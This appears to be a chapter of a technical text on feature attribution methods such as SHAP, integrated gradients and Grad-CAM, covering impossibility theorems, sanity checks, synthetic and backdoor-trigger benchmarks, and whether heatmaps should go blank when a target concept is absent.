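Users can draw false conclusions from an attribution even when the explainer meets reasonable requirements and makes no errors, because two models that behave in opposite ways can have the same attribution.

Suppose a lender's model has a single feature and the score is $f(x) = x(3 - 2x)$. An applicant has $x = 1$, and the reference input is 0. The score is 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference, so completeness allows only one attribution, +1. Raising $x$ would lower the applicant's score, although the positive attribution might suggest otherwise. The slope is $3 - 4x$, which is −1 at $x = 1$, and the score falls to 0.88 at $x = 1.1$ and 0 at $x = 1.5$. A second model, $g(x) = x$, gives the applicant the same score and attribution, but raising $x$ increases its score.

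The +1 correctly explains why the score is 1 and not 0, but it gives no information about the score at $x = 1.1$. People often read attributions as if they showed what would happen when the input changes. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses SHAP values to predict what would happen to a patient if someone acted on the highlighted feature.

Even the sign of a Shapley value can depend on the data a person is compared with. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), the score is $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person has the features (16, 4). The Shapley value of the second feature is the average of $x_2^2$ in the data minus this person's own $x_2^2$, which is 16. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, the average is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. In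 both cases, the slope of the score with respect to $x_2$ is −8 for this person, so lowering $x_2$ slightly would raise the score.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such cases are unavoidable for a large family of methods. They treat the user as carrying out a hypothesis test, using the attribution $\phi(f)$ for one input to choose between two claims about how the model behaves near that input. For example, $H_0$ might be that slightly raising a given feature lowers the output, and $H_1$ that it raises the output.

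A test $h$ is any rule that turns the attribution into a probability of choosing $H_1$. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing $H_1$ among all the models for which $H_1$ is true, and its specificity is the lowest probability of choosing $H_0$ among all those for which $H_0$ is true:

$$\mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big(1 - h(\phi(f))\big).$$

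A perfect test scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attribution and chooses $H_1$ with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. The theorem is that no test based on the attribution can beat this kind of guessing:

$$\mathrm{Spec} \leq 1 - \mathrm{Sens}.$$

It applies to any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. It also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near the input does little to restrict its behaviour elsewhere.

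Most of the proof consists of finding two models with the same attribution $\phi^*$, one for which $H_0$ is true and one for which $H_1$ is true. Because the user sees $\phi^*$ in both cases, the sensitivity can be at most $h(\phi^*)$ and the specificity at most $1 - h(\phi^*)$, and these limits add up to 1.

Such a pair is easy to build for one feature, with the input at 1 and the reference at 0. The first model is $f_1(x) = x$. The second climbs more steeply and then turns down just before it reaches the input:

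$$f_0(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{11}{9}\,x & \text{if } x \leq 0.9, \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.9. \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so both get an attribution of +1. Between 0.9 and 1.1, one model's output rises and the other's falls. We could have obtained any other attribution by changing the steepness of the first stretch, which changes the output at the reference. A ReLU network can make a bend like this with one extra neuron, so networks easily meet the richness assumption, but linear models don't meet it because they cannot bend.

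With several features, we can build one such function for each and add them. For such a sum, integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute to each feature the change in that feature's function. Any list of attributions can therefore occur with any pattern of rises and falls in the model's output near the input. If the reference is an average over a dataset, the construction still works if we adjust the model's output for other cases until the average is right.

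The difficulty arises even with one feature and exact calculations. The argument requires no retraining and, unlike Caraker and colleagues' theorem about rankings, does not depend on correlated features.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The result is about worst cases, because sensitivity and specificity are minimums over every model in the class. One unfavourable pair of models is therefore enough to establish the bound. Training may rarely produce such models, and the sign of an attribution might be a good guide for most real ones, but that would depend on what training tends to produce and would have to be measured. If the two models in each pair were equally likely, a user would also do no better than guessing on average.

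The theorem also does not apply to questions that the attribution answers by definition. For example, replacing $x = 1$ with the reference in the lender's model lowers the score by exactly 1, as the attribution indicates.

Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient does not satisfy completeness. They show that it can be used to answer questions about very small changes. At $x = 1$ the gradient of $f$ is −1, which correctly indicates that a slight increase would lower the applicant's score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for smooth models, any attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom equals gradient times input plus a remainder. In the lender's model, gradient times input is −1 and the remainder is +2, so the attribution is +1, which has the opposite sign to the gradient.

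However, a user cannot tell from a gradient how far from the input it stays accurate. The bend in $f_0$ could lie at 0.999 instead of 0.9. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative about the model's other predictions if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, or even that its slope never exceeds some limit. Gradients become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. In the lender's model, the slope changes by 4 for every unit of $x$. At $x = 0.5$ the slope is 1, so it must stay positive for at least another ¼ of a unit, and the score peaks at 0.75. An applicant who receives both the slope and the limit on how fast it changes can work out how far to trust the advice.

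### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem affects ordinary models by training ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets. They used the attributions for two tasks. The recourse task was to determine whether changing a feature would improve the outcome for the person concerned. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the model responded to a feature at all near the input.

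They plotted sensitivity against the false alarm rate, where random guessing gives a diagonal line. SHAP and integrated gradients often came close to that line. This suggests that the theorem matters in practice, although without summary scores the curves give a user little idea of what error rate to expect.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report figures from a small test inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into thousands of simpler features, and trained small classifiers, called probes, on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They computed attributions for the probes' outputs, then raised the activity of each of 116 features directly and measured how GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful"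 over "awful" changed.

For a probe with one hidden layer, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked the features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects of interventions were only 0.20 to 0.28, and Xie and Al-Moubayed could not distinguish their correlations with the direction of those effects from zero. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

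A linear probe's weights, which are also its gradient, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, while its attributions had a correlation of −0.05. This fits the distinction between slopes and contributions. However, these attributions were averaged over many reviews, which loses some information about direction. Attributions for single reviews did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.1 when the team switched features off.

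Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added an opinionated clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions picked out the affected features fairly well, with a score of 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.52. Perhaps the features for the missing word were now inactive, which left little to attribute.

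The weak correlations may overstate the problem. The attributions explain the probe, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words, and a feature can affect one without affecting the other. A fairer test would compute the attributions and measure the effects of the interventions on the same output.

### Asking the model directly

The practical lesson Bilodeau and colleagues draw from their theorem is that once a user has stated exactly what they want to know, they can often find out by running the model. We could not learn from the attribution whether raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 would improve the lender's score, but running the model at both values shows that the score falls from 1 to 0.88.

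Vaguer questions need more runs. An applicant might ask whether any change within certain limits would raise the score. We can try random changes within those limits. If a share $p$ of them would raise the score, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all miss is

$$(1 - p)^n .$$

But $p$ can shrink quickly as the number of features grows, because a random change rarely puts every feature in the right range at once. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example, the bound on the number of runs is about 20,000 for ten features, while the same formula gives 5 for one feature. A small credit model can do 20,000 runs in very little time. For a photograph, this random search is infeasible, and the user has to narrow the question first, for instance to a few regions of the image.

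To ask a precise question, the user also has to decide what counts as a realistic change. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare explanations to statistics such as an average, and argue that both need an interpretation that connects them to a question someone has. They complain that papers on explainers barely discuss this interpretation.

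Attributions still have one advantage over direct queries, because the user need not know in advance what to ask. A developer who has never thought about nectar feeders will not test a hummingbird detector on them, but may notice a bright patch over one on a heatmap. Günther and colleagues accept this use, and say that uninformative explanations can still help with exploring data or finding bugs. The sensible procedure is to treat the heatmap as a source of guesses and check each one on the model, for example by masking the feeder.

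Researchers can also train an explainer for a particular question. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks the internal parts of a language model by how much a given behaviour depends on them. Each training step picks a random number $k$, leaves roughly the $k$ highest-ranked parts alone, and replaces the activity of the others with activity from a different prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to make the model more likely to keep its original answer. After a single step, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients, but further training fits them more closely to the task.

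Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method because it produces only an ordering, so its scores have no total to add up to. More importantly, the user chooses the loss (the quantity that training minimises), and Bilodeau and colleagues had themselves called for methods that optimise the task directly. On a public benchmark for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, the method averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

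The benchmark tests almost the same task that the method is trained to do, so this result supports the advice to define the task first. It would be a mistake to use the ranking for a different task, such as predicting what would happen if a single part were removed and all the others stayed.

### When attributions come with a guarantee

Since 2022, researchers have looked for conditions under which an attribution supports conclusions about other inputs. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a sample of other inputs that the user could not rule out from the prediction alone. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, and its depth is the largest number of tests a case can go through.

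The SHAP values for an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can enclose each of the other cases in a sample in a box small enough to contain no such points, and assign any output to that box. If it offsets the effect on the average by changing outputs elsewhere, the SHAP values stay the same, whatever it predicts for the other cases. The same holds when SHAP values are given for any finite number of inputs.

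A tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, and because of this limit its SHAP values begin to restrict its predictions. The user has to know about the limit, so Günther and colleagues recommend that whoever supplies the explanation also state how complex the model is.

Their standard is strict in that it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. An attribution that makes some behaviour very unlikely might still be worth having. The standard is also lenient in another way, and they describe it as necessary but not sufficient. A depth-2 tree from *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows why. The tree has two features, each 0 or 1. With one choice of numbers, the output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is 0.4 if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.2 if $x_2 = 1$.

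For the input (1, 1), knowing $x_1$ is enough to determine the output, and changing $x_2$ alone has no effect. Yet the Shapley value is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$. When all four input combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.9. Fixing $x_1$ first raises it to 1, but fixing $x_1$ after $x_2$ lowers it from 1.1 to 1, so the two contributions cancel. A user who relied on these values to find the feature that determines the output would pick the wrong one, even in this very simple model. Létoffé and colleagues prove that similar examples exist among models whose output can change only at a limited rate and among arbitrarily smooth models.

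Users of SHAP often average the absolute values over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can go wrong even if a feature's value is exactly 0 for every case in the data. Their example has data arranged in a ring, but a grid of nine points is enough to see the problem. Suppose only the four combinations in bold occur, equally often, and the entries are the model's outputs:

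| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

The cases (0, 1) and (2, 1) differ only in $x_1$, and the model gives them opposite scores. But the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0 for all four cases. For (0, 1), the average output is 0. If we fix $x_1 = 0$ first and fill in $x_2$ from the data, the average falls to −1 because of the two entries of −3. If we fix $x_1$ after $x_2$, the output rises from 0 to 1. These two changes cancel, so SHAP attributes the whole score to $x_2$.

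The entries that cause the cancellation belong to combinations that never occur, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose computing SHAP values for those combinations too. In the grid, the SHAP value of $x_1$ at (0, 0) is −2, which shows that the model depends on $x_1$. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is 0 for every combination of values that the features take separately, the model's output does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations, and the feature can safely be removed. A version of this result covers SHAP values that are small but not zero. The only extra step in practice is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values.

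This guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, but it applies only to the model as a whole. A feature that matters to the model in general may still have no influence on a particular applicant's score.

Another proposal is to give attributions to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed there. Grouping helps when the difficulty comes from interactions between features, but it cannot recover the direction of change in the lender's model, which has only one feature.

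Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method that returns a single attribution, even if designed for recourse, can always point users towards a useful change and also ensure that the attribution varies only slightly when the input does. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with $x \leq -1$ or $x \geq 1$, and nobody can change $x$ by more than 1. An applicant at 0.1 can succeed only by moving up, so the attribution should be positive. An applicant at −0.1 can succeed only by moving down, so it should be negative. An attribution that varies smoothly must be 0 for some applicant between them, who gets no advice although a way to succeed exists. Fokkema and colleagues discuss letting the explainer return a set of attributions as one solution, so that an applicant at exactly 0 would learn that either direction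 works.

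## Can an explanation be wrong if none is uniquely right?

An explanation of the toy hummingbird detector's output for its photograph can be wrong, even though several are correct. The detector's logit is $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$, where $x_1$ is the brightness of the bird patch, which is 1 in the photograph. If the bird patch has brightness $r$ in the reference input, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the bird $1 - r$ points. Since $r$ lies between 0 and 1, the bird's share does too, so an attribution that gives the bird 2 points is wrong for every possible reference input.

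The user chooses the question, but the model determines which answers are true. More than one may be true, as with the three votes in the election, but some are always false. Defining an attribution as whatever the software returns would make every heatmap correct, but then nobody could infer anything about the model from a heatmap.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations exist to be discovered or whether people make them for a purpose. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, sort explanation methods into four groups by the assumptions in the papers that introduced them. In the first group, an explanation is a fact about the network that anyone can work out, such as the gradient. In the second, such facts exist, but researchers study them from a particular standpoint or for a particular task. Grad-CAM belongs here because its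 developers justified it by how well its heatmaps located objects. In the third, explanations exist only in human minds, and a good one matches what people expect. Mattioli and colleagues put LRP here because its paper relies mostly on visual examples. In the fourth, explanations exist only as comparisons. This group includes integrated gradients, which explain an input relative to a reference.

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that comparing methods across these groups may be difficult or even meaningless. The warning is fair when, for example, object location is used to judge a method that measures slopes. But a comparison can be objective even if it depends on a choice of starting point. The distance to a town depends on where the measurement starts, yet a signpost can still show the wrong distance. A lender may want an explanation that helps applicants improve their chances. That purpose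 affects which facts are worth reporting, but the explanation still fails if the model does not behave as described. An explanation that is false of the model would be acceptable only if a good explanation were one that matches people's expectations, which is a poor standard for anyone looking for faults.

### Highlighting what the network cannot use

Some heatmaps are wrong under every definition discussed so far. Grad-CAM usually starts from a network's last convolutional layer, which outputs a set of activation maps. These are small grids that record where in the image each of the layer's filters responded. For each map $B^{(v)}$, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a single weight $\alpha_v$. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with 0:

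$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v \alpha_v B^{(v)}\Big).$$

Because Grad-CAM uses a single weight for each activation map, it can be wrong when the later layers treat positions differently. Suppose the only map has a value of 2 at the top of the image and 3 at the bottom, and the class score is 4 times the top value. The gradients are 4 and 0, so the weight is their average, 2. Grad-CAM gives 4 to the top and 6 to the bottom, although the bottom has no effect on the score.

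Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau produced this failure in a realistic network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They used the design of VGG16, a standard image classifier, and permanently set some weights to zero so that the final layers received nothing from the lower part of the activation maps. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, therefore could not affect any class score. After training on ImageNet, the network still had the correct class among its top five for 87.0 per cent of the validation photographs, compared with 90.4 per cent for the same network without the blind area.

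They then made test images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind part, and measured how much of each heatmap's intensity lay in the blind part. A map that leaves the blind part empty scores 0, and a uniform map would score 49. For images made from two photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.7. Seven of the eight methods in the Grad-CAM family highlighted the blind part, and one of them, EigenCAM, scored 51.7, worse than a uniform map. The exception, HiResCAM, scored 0.0. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, so it would assign zero to the bottom of the small example.

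The seven methods are wrong for every choice of reference input, because in the blind part the gradient and the Shapley values are zero and no minimal sufficient subset contains any of the pixels. Most users take a highlighted region to be one that the network relied on, though one could coherently read Grad-CAM's map as showing where the filters relevant to a class responded, whether or not the network used the response. The failure depends on the network's design. ResNet50 averages each activation map over all positions just before its final layer, so the gradient is the same at every position in a map, and using a single weight for the map loses no information.

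### Scrambling the weights

Another way to expose an error is to damage the network and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. They reasoned that a heatmap that looks the same afterwards cannot help debug the network. In a second test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

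The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. The guided backpropagation heatmaps barely changed, however many layers of weights the researchers scrambled. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model.

After the weights were scrambled, heatmaps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs changed so much that the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero almost immediately. With a black reference, both methods assign zero to black pixels whatever the weights are, so the shape of a handwritten digit on a black background appears even for a useless network.

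Later studies dispute what this test shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, even a random network has little else to respond to, so a correct map might highlight the object for both the trained and the random network. The study therefore used pictures containing a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both passed this version of the test.

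The two findings are compatible. In some settings, guided backpropagation responds to what a network has learned, so it is not completely independent of the model. But on ImageNet photographs it gave nearly the same heatmap for a working network and a ruined one, so a developer could not have used it to tell them apart.

Passing the test supports an explanation less strongly than failing it counts against one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised, and suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A heatmap could then change, and so pass the test, simply because it is noisier. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM passes Adebayo and colleagues' tests, yet it still highlights regions that the network cannot use.

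### Data and models built by hand

Researchers can also teach a network a rule that they know in advance and check whether explainers recover it. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, did this with a benchmark called SMERF. Its images are black squares that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, in random positions. The label follows one of seven rules. In the simplest, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. In a more complex rule, the label depends on whether the small box is present if the large box is there, and on the letter if the large box is absent. After training, the team confirmed that the network had learned the rule by testing it on new images with every combination of objects that the rule covers.

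An explanation counted as successful if more than half of the total attribution fell on the objects that mattered under the rule. With the two simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient and guided backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed for every combination of objects under both simple rules, although DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. With the five complex rules, only one method ever succeeded for every combination, and it did so under just one rule. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object in every image, so a user could not have worked out which rule the network followed.

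These failures are serious for anyone who wants to learn a network's rule from its heatmaps. They are weaker evidence that the attributions are false, because Kim and colleagues checked the network's labels, while attributions usually explain its logits. A letter that lowers a logit from 8 to 6 does not change the label, but it does change the number the explainer divides up.

*FunnyBirds*, by contrast, tests explanations against the network's measured responses. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth drew 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can remove a part and record how much the logit falls. This is difficult with ordinary photographs, because a network may respond strangely to a bird with a black rectangle over its beak. The FunnyBirds training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has learned what such birds look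 like.

One of the FunnyBirds tests shows how a benchmark can accept several right answers. Often more than one set of parts is enough to identify a species. If $P$ is the set of parts that an explanation marks as important, and $P_1, P_2, \dots$ are the sufficient sets, the score is

$$\max_i \frac{|P \cap P_i|}{|P_i|}.$$

Suppose a bird's beak and tail together identify its species, and so do its wings and feet. An explanation that marks either pair scores 1, and one that marks only the beak scores ½. Marking all five of the bird's parts would also score 1, so a separate test penalises explanations that include parts or background objects with almost no effect on the logit. An explanation that marks the beak and tail can also score 1 when the network actually relies on the wings and feet. Further tests check for this by removing either the marked parts or all the others and checking the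 network's prediction.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explainers. Most explainers were fairly good at finding the parts that mattered, but all were weak at ranking them by importance. For the correct ranking, they measured each part's importance by how much the logit falls when only that part is missing. They acknowledge that this assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do. Redundant parts can all count as unimportant, like the votes in the election.

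In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a synthetic framework that extends this approach to silhouettes of the birds, time series made by tracing their outlines, and tables of numbers. None of the nine explainers they tested was consistently faithful. On a similarity score where 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for time series. For tables, the gradient reached 0.98, while integrated gradients scored 0.64 and an approximation of Shapley values 0.60.

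The results for tables reflect the definition of importance more than the quality of the explainers. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered each feature by one hundredth of its range and recorded the change in the output, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. The network had learned from a formula that includes the term $0.5 \sin(\pi x_1 / 2)$. This curve is flat at $x_1 = 1$, so a small decrease there has almost no effect, but going from 0 to 1 adds 0.5. Integrated gradients with a zero reference measure this total change, so their lower score does not show that they measured it badly.

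### Patches that have no effect

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoid training a special network. They leave an ordinary one unchanged and construct an input about which the correct answer is known. The input is an image of random noise with two small patches. An optimisation program adjusts the pixels of the first patch to activate one class, $a$. It adjusts the second to activate another class, while keeping the score $f_a$ of class $a$ the same with and without this patch. If $X$ is the noise image, the program minimises

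$$\big(f_a(X_{1,2}) - f_a(X_1)\big)^2 + \big(f_a(X_2) - f_a(X)\big)^2$$

together with a term that activates the other class. The subscripts indicate which patches the image contains. The second patch then makes no difference to class $a$, whether or not the first is there, so an explanation of class $a$ should give it nothing.

They made 1,000 such images and scored each method on how much attribution it gave to the patch with no effect, where 0 is ideal. A method that searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction scored 0.05 and Grad-CAM 0.14. Integrated gradients scored 0.53, the gradient 0.84 and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, 1.03. Grad-CAM's low score is consistent with its failure in the blind region, because the network here appears to have been a ResNet, for which using a single weight per activation map does no harm.

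The test is close to decisive for a method meant to measure the effect of removing a patch, apart from a small remaining effect of about 7 per cent of the output. It is less fair to integrated gradients, which also depend on how the model scores faint versions of both patches. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two patches, from 0 to 1, and let the score be $a + ab(1-b)$. Completely adding or removing the second patch never changes this score, but adding it at half strength does. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give the second patch −⅙. This value is correct for integrated gradients, but it will mislead a user who reads it as the effect of removing the patch.

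Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tried something similar with a feature that was unrelated to the label during training. In the test images, for instance, they added a bright pixel in the top-left corner whenever the label was 1. LIME and SHAP tended to give such features credit. This is not necessarily an error, because a network can respond to a bright pixel that it never learned to use. Khakzar and colleagues' approach is safer because it constructs the feature to have no effect and then checks that it has none.

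### Deletion, annotation and prediction

On real data, the most common test is deletion. A tester removes features in the order an explanation ranks them and measures how quickly the model's score falls. The result is a fact about the model, but it depends on what replaces the deleted features, much as an attribution depends on its reference input. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that the replacement rule can be chosen so that a deletion test matches SHAP or LIME exactly and gives that method a perfect score. A deletion test can therefore show whether an explanation predicts the effects of one kind of removal, but a low test score does not refute an explanation that answers a different question.

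Human annotations are even weaker evidence, because an accurate map can score lower for highlighting a nectar feeder outside the annotator's box. Rawal and colleagues add that an annotation is the same for every model, so scoring against it favors explainers that hide the differences between models that make the same prediction in different ways.

They propose three principles for a better test. Its result should depend on the particular case and model, but not on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Their own test, AXE, works on tables of data. For each case, it takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for the original case. The score is the share of correct predictions.

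Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models manipulated to hide discrimination. Such a model bases its predictions on race or gender for realistic inputs, but on a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate to query it. Both explainers then report the harmless feature as the most important. Their numbers may be accurate for the artificial inputs, but they are wrong for an applicant the model rejected based on gender.

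The test used ten manipulated models and three datasets on credit and crime. For each model, the researchers wrote explanations that each named a single feature. AXE scored the explanation naming the protected feature above those naming harmless ones for all ten models. A deletion test that altered the top-ranked feature was wrong for three models, and one that altered the remaining features was wrong for seven, because both deletion tests relied on the same unrealistic inputs that had fooled the explainers.

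However, AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In the photographs used to train the two toy detectors, the bird and feeder patches are always equally bright, so either patch predicts the output perfectly. AXE therefore gives the top score to an explanation that names the bird and to one that names the feeder, for both detectors. More generally, if two models give the same outputs for every case in the dataset, AXE must give any particular explanation the same score for both. This limits how well it can satisfy its own second principle. AXE works well for detecting explanations unrelated to a model's decisions but poorly for choosing between correlated features.

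### Planted triggers and the blank map

Researchers can also plant a fault in a large network and test whether explainers reveal it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) further trained an ImageNet classifier on data in which a few images had an added patch and a false label. Afterwards, pasting a smiley-face emoji into a photograph made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. The team ran 16 attribution methods on images with such patches and compared each heatmap with the patch's outline.

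An early version of the comparison used the average difference between each heatmap, with values from −1 to 1, and a correct map with 1 inside the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but 15 of the 16 almost always did worse than a completely blank map. The exception was a fairly simple method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because the error measure favours a blank map. The trigger was 64 pixels square in an image 224 pixels square, so it covered about 8 per cent of the image, and a blank map has an average error of only 0.08. A heatmap that is at full strength over the whole trigger and 0.1 everywhere else has a higher average error, 0.09, although anyone looking at it would spot the emoji at once. A heatmap has a lower error than the blank map only if its average value inside the trigger is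 more than 11 times its average absolute value outside. A map that marks one pixel of the trigger and nothing else meets this condition, though hardly anyone would find it useful.

The comparison shows that most of the methods spread a good deal of attribution outside the trigger, but not that their heatmaps were uninformative or that a blank map would have been a good explanation. A blank map may be the right output when the target concept is absent, but here it would have hidden the fact that the emoji caused the label. Some of the attribution outside the trigger may have been correct, because the rest of the photograph can also affect the "bullfrog" logit.

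A later version of the comparison used correlation instead of average difference. On this measure the hazy heatmap scores perfectly, because correlation ignores a uniform background, and a blank map has no score because its values never vary. Most methods still struggled to beat the edge detector. This is stronger evidence against them, since an edge detector uses no information about the network, although it can easily find a conspicuous emoji with sharp features. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* varies how visible the trigger is, which makes it harder to score well just by outlining a conspicuous object.

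For developers, the useful measure would be whether people can identify the trigger from the heatmaps. Casper and colleagues tested tools that generate images from scratch to reveal what a network responds to in this way. The attribution methods had an easier task than in real debugging, because the team gave them images that already contained the trigger. A developer who had never thought of emojis would probably have no such images.

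## Should the map be blank when the target concept is absent?

The photographs that the network labelled "bullfrog" because of an emoji contained no bullfrog. If maps had to be blank whenever the target concept is absent, they would have hidden the emoji's effect on the prediction. Whether a map should be blank depends on the model's output and what the user wants to know, as well as on what is in the picture.

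### Three questions about an empty street

Suppose a driverless car has a detector that gives each photograph one logit and labels it "pedestrian" if the logit is above 0. A photograph of an empty street gets −3, so it is correctly labelled "no pedestrian". If an engineer asks where the detector found evidence of a pedestrian, the answer is nowhere, and a blank map is a natural way to show that. A bright patch on a lamp post would suggest that the post had nearly caused a false detection, and the engineer might spend a day looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Similarly, a bright patch on a healthy patient's scan could lead a doctor to look for a tumour in normal tissue.

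The engineer might instead ask why the detector's output was "no pedestrian". A blank map is a poor answer, because parts of the picture may have lowered the score, and the absence of a feature can also affect it. Even if nothing in particular lowered the score, telling the engineer that "no pedestrian" is the detector's default would be more informative than a blank map.

The third case is a false alarm. Another empty street has a life-size poster of a man at a bus stop, and the detector gives the image a score of +2. The map should highlight the poster because it raised the score, even though there is no pedestrian. A blank map would hide the fault from the engineer who needs to find it. A test based on human annotations would give the blank map a good score, since the annotator would have no pedestrian to mark.

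There is also an argument against blank maps for correct rejections. If the poster had raised the score only to −0.2, the label would have been correct, but the engineer would still want to know about the poster. So a map should fade as the model's evidence weakens, rather than go blank as soon as the label turns negative.

### Why common methods still highlight something

Suppose the detector gives a black image a logit of −5. With that image as the reference input, completeness requires the attributions for the first empty street to add up to −3 − (−5) = +2. Integrated gradients might give +1.5 to the road and +0.5 to the lamp post. These attributions correctly explain why the street scores higher than a black image, but it would be a mistake to read them as evidence that a pedestrian is present. If the logit for "no pedestrian" is always 0, the probability of a pedestrian has only risen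 from 0.7 to 4.7 per cent.

A reference input with the same score doesn't guarantee a blank map, because a blank map requires every attribution to be 0. If the reference is a different empty street that also gets −3, the attributions only have to add up to 0, which they would with +1 for a brighter road and −1 for a missing tree.

The plain gradient uses no reference input, but its map is blank only where the classifier's score for the target concept is completely flat. In most photographs of empty streets, some tiny change to the pixels would raise that score, and the gradient correctly shows which pixels to change. Readers can easily mistake this information about possible changes for evidence already in the picture.

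Grad-CAM can go blank, because it replaces negative values with 0. If its only activation map has values of 2 and 3 and a weight of −1, the weighted values are −2 and −3, and both become 0. But a single slightly positive value is enough to produce a bright spot, because software often rescales each heatmap to the full range of colours:

$$a_i \;\mapsto\; \frac{a_i - \min_j a_j}{\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j} .$$

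After this step, the largest value in every map is 1. A pixel that adds 0.001 to the probability on an empty street can get the same bright red as a pixel that adds 0.5 in a photograph of a real pedestrian.

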